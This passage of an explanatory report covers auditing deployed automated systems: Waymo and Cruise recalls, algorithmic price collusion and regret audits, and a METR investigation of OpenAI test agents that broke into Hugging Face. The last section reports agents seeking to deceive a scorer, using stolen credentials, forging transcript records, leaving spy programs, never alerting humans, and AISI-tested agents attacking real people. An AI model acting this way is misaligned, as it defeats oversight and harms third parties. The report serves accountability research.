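The counts alone are not enough to conclude that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the recall query, and Waymo's fleet was driving more each month. Suppose the cars met 4,000 stopped buses before the fix and passed 20 of them, then met 15,000 afterwards and passed 30. Sixty per cent of the passes would have come after the fix, even though the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the cars had instead passed 75 buses after the fix, the rate would have stayed at 0.5%, and NHTSA's statement is consistent with both cases.

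The right measure of exposure is the number of stopped school buses the cars met. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered one, and to give the date, reason and version number of every relevant software change. Investigators could use those answers to calculate the incident rate per encounter before and after each change. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has withheld even the total number of incidents, so the public cannot calculate these rates.

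Waymo says in its defence that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. By the 3/n rule, if its cars had met 300 stopped buses since then without passing one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. After 30,000, it could be no higher than 0.01%. But the lack of citations doesn't prove that the cars have committed no violations. Schools close for the summer, so there are fewer buses to pass, and in Austin nobody had noticed the passes until the district checked its cameras.

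Evidence about a policy does not automatically carry over to its repaired version. A recall should therefore oblige the company to repeat the measurement that revealed the fault. For the school buses, that would mean reviewing footage from the same cameras for several months after the fix and dividing the number of passes by the number of encounters. Waymo validated its fix before release, but that validation could not show how remote assistants would answer questions on a busy street in January.

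Both investigations were still open in early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's software will have changed many times by then.

Other repairs also need checking. Earlier in 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and NHTSA noted that the company had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

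### Cruise and the missing part of the crash

NHTSA could use the district's videos to investigate the school bus cases. After a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, officials depended much more on the company involved, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

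Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order described the collision but left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had known about the dragging when they met officials the day after the crash. The staff played a video of the crash without mentioning it, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing that part. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

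The collision appeared in the data as a crash with an injured pedestrian, so a count of crashes would have been correct throughout. But the part for which Cruise's software was most clearly to blame was missing. After a human driver caused the first impact, the taxi's own policy made it move again with the pedestrian underneath. The current order still relies on a written account from the company, and lets the company ask NHTSA to keep parts of that account confidential.

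NHTSA's questions to Waymo in December 2025 were harder to answer selectively. For any reportable crash, the agency demanded recordings of any remote assistance and all video from 30 seconds before contact until the car had come to a stable stop, a period that would have included the dragging.

### What UN rules require once a car is on the road

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when it suspects a defect. Many other countries, including Japan and those of the EU, apply UN regulations that require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. Approval relies mainly on evidence from before release, so the rules for automated driving add duties that continue afterwards.

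UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer must show that it has processes to monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the system, deal with any safety gaps they reveal, and update the vehicles. It must report critical incidents to the approval authority. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre.

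Regulation No. 157 does not cover driverless taxis. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems that would extend in-service monitoring and reporting to these taxis. Manufacturers would have to keep checking whether the safety claims they made to obtain approval hold up on the road.

A duty to monitor "incidents" is wider than a duty to report crashes, and could cover a car that passes a stopped school bus. But the manufacturer still does the monitoring and writes the report. To avoid a repeat of the Cruise case, an approval authority would need the right to see the original recordings, and staff with time to watch them to the end.

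## Pricing algorithms: testing for collusion from sales records

Pricing programs can together cause harm that none of them causes alone. Two shops may each use a program that raises profits and breaks no rule, yet customers of both may pay more because of how the programs respond to each other. An auditor who tested either program against a rival with fixed prices might find nothing wrong.

### How programs can settle on high prices

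Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,500 a day until the rival responds. Both then earn €600 a day during a five-day price war. If the rival responds after one day, the station that undercut gains €500 and then loses €2,000. If the rival takes a week, the station gains €3,500 before losing €2,000, so undercutting is profitable. Software that reacts within minutes therefore makes undercutting less attractive and high prices easier to sustain, even if the owners never speak to each other.

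Many economists call high prices "collusion" only if they depend on sellers rewarding a rival for keeping its price up and punishing it for a cut. Prices can also be high because a program has failed to find a more profitable price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran simulations that could distinguish these two causes.

Their sellers used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updates one score:

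new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest score. They are not told to collude and can communicate only through prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0% (the profit under competition) to 100% (the profit if one owner controlled both sellers). Across a wide range of settings, pairs of programs reached 70–90%. In the main experiment, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

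The researchers then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually raised their prices, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit more than 95% of the time. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory, and so could not react to a cut, or when they gave little weight to the future. This is good evidence that the high prices depended on punishment for price cuts and did not just result from poor learning.

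It is less clear how often this would happen in a real market. In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle down, or 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) also cites a re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude.

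### Margins at German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so researchers could look for signs of collusion in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

No public record shows which stations bought the software. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise how they and their coauthors inferred adoption in the study. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its price followed crude oil and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around mid-2017.

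Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect higher profits anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the price minus the station's costs) by about 15%.

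Stations with no local competitor saw no significant increase in margins after adopting the pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. After adoption, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

An auditor who studied a lone adopter would have concluded that the software was harmless. The pattern fits collusion better than it fits the main innocent explanation, that the software predicts demand well, because better prediction should also help a station without competitors. The evidence is still indirect. If a brand changed its pricing policy in other ways when it bought the software, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of those changes. Clark and Ershov also could not tell whether neighbouring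 stations used the same program, and they know of no direct evidence that any company broke the law.

### Sellers run by language models

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two sellers run by GPT-4 into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the competitor was also a program. In every round, each model received recent prices and its own sales, wrote down its plans, and set a price.

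Within 300 rounds, prices settled well above the competitive level. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, though a compliance officer would probably have approved either version. One told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other stated that a lower price usually leads to more sales. Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

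Fish and colleagues could also test a possible cause by rewinding the simulation, replacing a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and running it again. The model then set substantially higher prices. This shows that such plans can raise prices, but not that they explain most of the rise, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences the models wrote mentioned a price war. In some runs prices went above the monopoly level, which costs the sellers money, so part of the effect may be poor pricing.

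The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models selling several products divided the market between them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a price rise of about 22% in one line of research, which fell to 7–10% when the sellers used different programs. According to Fish and colleagues, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

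### Calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a pricing program through the records of its use, which cover the situations that it and its rivals actually created. They see problems with reading the program's code or testing it in a laboratory. The code of a neural network reveals little about how it will behave. Laboratory tests can cover only a few of the situations a program will meet, and a company can design software to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

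Their measure is *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret. It is the average profit per round that a seller could have gained by consistently replacing each price it used with some other, given what its rivals did:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t)]

T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price in round t, and c is the cost of one unit. x_t(p) is the number of units the seller would have sold in round t at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. σ is a rule for replacing the prices the seller charged, such as "charge 8 whenever you charged 10". The formula uses the most profitable such rule.

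For example, suppose a seller with a unit cost of 4 can charge 8 or 10, and always charges 10. It sells 5 units a round and earns 6 × 5 = 30. At a price of 8, it would have sold 9 units and earned 4 × 9 = 36. Its regret is 6, so it fails the test if the regulator's threshold is 1.

The seller may have had a good reason to stay at 10, if a cut would have started a price war. Regret ignores that possibility because it holds the rivals' prices fixed. A seller that gives up 6 a round to avoid a price war therefore has high regret, which is how the measure detects collusion. Holding rivals' prices fixed is also the most debatable part of the proposal. In 1988 Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues answer that suitable programs already exist, so a regulator can reasonably require sellers to use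 them. The rule would still forbid a program from using foresight that the law allows a human manager.

The formula replaces each price separately because a simpler test, which checks whether one fixed price would have earned more, is easy to pass. In an example with prices between 0 and 1, Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that recognises buyers who can't pay much, charging them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned the seller more, but charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have, and calibrated regret detects this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that the simpler test can miss high prices even when no seller has private information.

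Sellers can still raise prices together for ordinary reasons. If all the hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, each can have zero regret.

### Estimating regret from the logs

Sales records show how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at another price. The program therefore has to try other prices now and then, and record the probability of choosing each one.

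Suppose the seller in the example charges 8 in a random 10% of rounds. The auditor divides the 9 units sold in each of those rounds by 0.1, which gives 90, and counts the other rounds as zero. The average over all rounds is 9, which is the correct figure for sales at a price of 8. A plain average of sales at 8 would be wrong if the program tended to choose that price on busy days, and dividing by the probability corrects for this.

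The 2024 version of the audit required a program to give every possible price some chance in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and assumes that sales at an untried price would have been as high as possible, so a seller can't pass by leaving prices untried. Raising a price never increases sales, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than at the next lower price the program did try. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that the whole market would have bought. With a market of 20 units, a seller that only charged 10 would get a regret of 4 × 20 − 30 = 50.

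The auditor also doesn't know the seller's costs, and the seller has a reason to overstate them. Hartline and colleagues let the regulator set a plausible range of costs and use the one that gives the lowest regret. This can change the verdict on the seller that always charges 10.

| Assumed unit cost | Profit at 10 | Profit at 8 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 27 | 2 |
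| 5.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

If the regulator accepts that the cost could be 5.5, the seller's price looks competitive. This can happen without any dishonesty. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, above an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was about 0.003, so it would have passed. The remedy is to investigate costs in the industry and narrow the range of costs the regulator accepts. Companies that supply pricing software could also log the costs their customers enter.

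A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice the threshold. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below the threshold will almost certainly pass, and one whose true regret is above twice the threshold will almost certainly fail. Sellers in between could pass or fail. Passing means that, for some plausible cost, the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to its rivals. The result covers only the program's behaviour during the period in the records. A program that chose at random whether to collude would pass if it happened to choose not to, so a regulator would need to keep auditing.

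### How much data the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues prove that the test is reliable after

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/q + 1)²

rounds. Here k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, r the threshold, α the accepted chance of a wrong result, and q the smallest probability with which the program chooses any price it uses. The formula measures sales as a share of the market, so a threshold of 1 in a market of 20 units becomes r = 0.05.

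For the invented seller, with two prices, q = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 197 million rounds. That would take a program about 370 years at one price a minute, or about six years at one price a second. The number of rounds grows quickly with more prices or rarer experiments.

The formula gives an amount of data that is always enough, so an audit might work with much less. But the margin of error in the pass rule comes from the same mathematics, and even an honest seller fails if it has too few records. The 2025 paper says the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. A landlord who sets a few hundred rents a year could not use it to prove anything.

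### Can prices stay high when regret is low?

If every seller in a market has low calibrated regret, prices approach an equilibrium in which no seller could gain by changing its own price. This rules out collusion but not high prices. In Hartline and colleagues' example, the equilibrium prices are 0.50 and 0.55, well above the sellers' costs of 0.1 and 0.2. A monopolist charging the monopoly price has no regret, so a town's only petrol station could charge that price and still pass the audit.

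A more serious difficulty arises when only one seller has low regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can then come close to the monopoly level even if neither program contains a threat.

In an invented example, two sellers have no costs and charge whole-number prices from 1 to 10. One buyer arrives each round and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price down to 1 or 2. Seller A uses a low-regret program, while Seller B ignores its rival and tosses a coin each round to charge either 4 or 10. If A charges 3, it always makes the sale and earns 3. If it charges 9, it makes the sale half the time and earns 4.5 on average, so its program learns to charge 9. B sells at 4 in the other rounds and earns 2 on average. The buyer pays 6.5 on average, and both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

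No one in this market punishes anyone, and B's program doesn't take A's prices into account, so a law against programs that threaten their rivals would not apply. An audit of A alone would find nothing, because A's price is the best response to B's behaviour.

Hartline and colleagues reply that B would fail the audit. With A charging 9, B could have charged 8 in every round and earned 8 instead of 2, so its regret is 6. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices become competitive when both sellers have low calibrated regret, so the two papers disagree more about what counts as collusion than about the mathematics.

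The reply works only if the regulator audits every seller, because a competitor that sets prices by hand could act as B without being covered by a rule for algorithms. B would also fail the audit for using a simple pricing rule that any badly run shop might adopt. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who only price badly would fail, and argue that a business seeking profit has no good reason to use a program that does so. That is fair for a large online retailer, but harsh on a small one that bought poor software.

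Auditing every seller separately may still miss collusion. Xu and colleagues describe a kind of coordinated bidding in auctions that shows only when an auditor compares several bidders' records, so tests of price levels cannot detect it and regret audits may be unable to tell it apart from honest bidding.

### Testing for punishment directly

An auditor with access to the programs could repeat the experiment of Calvano and colleagues by entering a price cut and watching the response. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) develops this idea. The auditor records what frozen copies of the sellers' programs would charge after every combination of past prices, then maps how the market would move from one combination to the next. When programs collude by reward and punishment, many routes back to the high price tend to pass through the same few combinations.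 In simulations with Q-learning, two measures of this pattern were strongly correlated with collusive profits.

This test needs no information about costs, so it might expose a seller that passed the regret audit by appearing to have high costs. It would probably miss Seller B, which never reacts to anything. It is also much harder to apply to a language model than to a Q-learning program with 225 situations, because the language model's answer depends on its instructions, its notes and a hundred rounds of history.

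### What American law covers

In recent decisions, American courts have treated high prices as illegal collusion only when there was an agreement between competitors. Sellers that keep prices high merely by watching each other do not break the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law.

Software that competitors share is easier to challenge legally, because it can carry information between them. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used its program to share confidential data and align their rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. San Francisco went further and banned automated rent-setting. Hartline and colleagues criticise this ban for also excluding programs that increase competition. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force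 since January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends.

Enforcers also expect companies to understand their own programs. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

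None of this clearly applies to two programs that learn separately from public prices, as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, because their owners have made no agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends requiring pricing programs to have low calibrated regret, which would remove the need to prove an agreement. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers update prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on what their programs take into account, which supports restricting the data that programs may use. A regulator could enforce such a limit without hundreds of millions of sales records, but it would need access to the programs to check compliance.

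## Groups of AI agents: reconstructing what happened from logs

When pricing programs jointly keep prices high, an auditor may have little to study except the prices. Agents built on language models can leave more evidence, because they can write to each other and many write out their reasoning before they act. In July 2026 a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of their messages and reasoning survived, so outside investigators could try to work out which agents did what, and why.

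The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### A test that reached a real company

The agents were taking an evaluation, not working for customers. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

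About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off. How often these agents misbehaved is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents do.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same internal store of software packages. On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. In their reasoning, they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

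The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, got into the company's servers on 11 July, and lost access on 13 July. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when heavy use of the package store by earlier agents caused an outage. It paused some evaluations and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages those agents had left. OpenAI let experiments restart on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. As with Waymo's software fix for school buses, someone needed to check after the repair whether the behaviour had stopped.

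### Matching messages to agents

METR worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the main message board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could identify the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages on the attack and identified the agents behind a quarter of them.

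OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for the board's name, some of which were already in the first set. METR repeated its test on the combined set of about 1,300. It found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, identified a likely writer for six more, and could not trace the last one.

METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. One failure in 100 gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the missing share, using the same calculation as for fatal crashes earlier. The sample therefore supports "over 95%", though perhaps not "well over". The test is still a good one because investigators can run it on any collection of logs that a company has selected.

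The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a check against 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The day-by-day order of events is therefore reliable, but a claim that one agent acted minutes before another may not be.

From these records, METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents.

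### Why the agents attacked

METR's analysis suggests that most agents were mainly seeking information about the scorer. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, instead described a break-in to steal solutions to the test.

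| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling model had to assign each agent one main motive, it assigned the scorer to about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts to about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and considers these two motives hard to separate. An agent seeking another agent's transcript might have been looking for the answer or for clues about scoring. Slightly different instructions to the labelling model could change the ranking.

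The evidence that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds is stronger, because many of them wrote that it was. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

### Gaps in the reconstruction

The agents falsified the record of a command or its result in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer. METR's first search for deception still missed them, and more skilful forgeries would be harder to find.

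The message board may also be incomplete. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted much, but cannot rule it out.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, since the other agents had approved the action.

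OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July and to seven questions. METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that a company with these powers could not receive a truly independent report. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data was inadequate. Those visits raised the share of the board's activity that METR could trace from roughly 30% to more than 90%. But METR had no right to these visits, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first.

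### How a group differs from a single agent

Testing one agent can lead auditors to badly underestimate what a group will do. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a forbidden system. If they work in isolation, an average of 1.2 agents will get in. If they share a message board, the chance that at least one finds a way in is 1 − 0.999^1200, or 70%, and then all 1,200 can use it. Sharing raises the average number with access to about 840, even if the agents' capability and honesty stay the same.

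About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face when one agent confirmed a method for reading the company's files. Hundreds more then switched to the attack.

The group could also learn things that no single agent could. OpenAI shut each agent down after it submitted its answer, so an agent could not watch the scorer run. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran. Leaving such a program could make an agent fail its own task and did not benefit it. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, often choosing agents with little budget left.

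Researchers cannot tell from METR's data how much of the misconduct the board caused. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to go looking for a way to cheat, and so to find the board. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had found it. To isolate the board's effect, researchers would have to give agents identical tasks and decide at random which agents could see the others' messages.

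A fair comparison would also have to give the group and the single agent equal computing budgets. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists who all earned the same reward. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the full organisation scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Across the study's tests, however, a single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole group recovered about four fifths of the group's advantage.

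Zarov and colleagues also tested how training for a shared reward affected safety. The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report refused. But as training went on, they became less likely to tell a human about a planned takeover or cyberattack. A safety test that counted only refusals would have missed this decline. In a third scenario, on whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this.

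### Rerunning an incident with one fact changed

Logs record what an agent did and wrote, but not what would have stopped it. An investigator can study that by *replay*, which means restoring the situation before the action, changing one fact, running the model many times, and comparing how often it takes the action with and without the change. Fish and colleagues did this in their pricing simulation by replacing a model's plans and running it again.

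One example of a replay comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute has since changed its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

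An investigator could replay the runs with an added sentence saying that the maintainer is a real person with no part in the test, and see whether agents still attack. Agents attacked in about 8% of the original runs. If the added sentence halved that rate, the investigator would need about 550 runs with it and 550 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting each run just before the agent decides whether to attack can reduce the number needed. If half of those runs lead to an attack without the added sentence, about 55 of each version are enough to detect a halving.

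A result from such a late starting point applies only to an agent that has already reached that point. With a group, the investigator must also decide how to handle the other agents. Keeping their messages fixed shows how one agent responds to the group, but not how the group would have responded if that agent had refused.

METR could not replay the Hugging Face attack with the model that did most of it, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and closed off access, even for its own researchers. That is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but replay is possible only if the operator keeps a secure copy of the model and its test environment that investigators can run.

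Replay results are also hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. It may attack more often because it expects nobody to be hurt, or less often because it expects to be watched. Suppose two models both attack in 40% of runs they treat as real and 5% of runs they treat as tests. If the older model treats 20% of runs as tests and the newer one treats 80% as tests, they attack in 33% and 12% of all runs respectively. The newer model would look much safer in replay even though the two would behave the same in real use.

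An investigator can sort the runs by whether the model wrote that it was being tested. This helps, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and its belief about being tested may be wrong. Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In the Hugging Face case, the agents treated the task as a test in their reasoning, but treated Hugging Face as a real company outside it. An auditor therefore needs to find out both whether a model recognised the test and what it believed its target was.

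### What an agent's records must contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action, c is its context, ν indicates whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection against changes to the record. Each part requires its own evidence, and the Hugging Face incident tested all five.

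| What the auditor needs to know | How the Hugging Face records did |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Some transcripts showed commands the agents had not run |
| In what context? | System resets erased parts of many transcripts |
| Did it comply with the policy? | Clear, because the instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag |
| Who was responsible? | METR had to match names the agents chose for themselves to transcripts |
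| Can the evidence be trusted? | Agents gained control of the system that held their messages |

Compliance is often harder to judge. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, no matter how many events are recorded. For example, a company might require a person's approval before an agent emails a customer. If the log records every email but no approvals, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent complied.

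The approval record also has to include who gave the approval. During the attack, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and another agent refused. If the log recorded only "permission requested" and "permission refused", the exchange would look like a working safeguard, even though both agents belonged to the group that was breaking the rules. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

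Operators also need to give each agent an identity that it cannot change. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another on the board. The agents then invented a system of cryptographic signatures, which identified them more reliably than the company's records did. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages.

Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection for the log itself. The lowest lets anyone with access change an entry unnoticed. The second prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. The third stores in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. The highest uses a digital signature, so an outsider can check the log without trusting the system that produced it. None of these levels would have exposed the false command results, because the results were already false when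 they were logged.

Nian and colleagues also propose an *Auditability Card*, a short report, based on the model card, that describes an agent system. Customers could use it to compare systems before an incident instead of discovering afterwards that the logs are useless.

### Grading the auditor's independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

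*Principal independence* depends on who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the audited party, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3. *Substrate independence* depends on whether the auditor's AI tools share a model or other components with the system under audit. *Evidence independence* depends on who could have altered the records. An agent's own account scores 0, and logs score 1 if the agent cannot alter them but its provider can. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

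Shared components matter because two similar models may miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models reviewing the logs each miss a problem with probability p = 0.2, the chance that both miss it is 4% if their misses are unrelated, 12% if the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1, in which case the second model adds nothing. A panel of n similar models is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8.

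METR's investigation would score 0 overall on this scale, the same as a company that reviews itself. It falls short of 3 on the first measure because METR had no enforceable access, although it took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It scores 0 on the second because Sol reviewed other copies of Sol. On the third, logs held by the provider would normally earn 1, but the agents had falsified parts of them.

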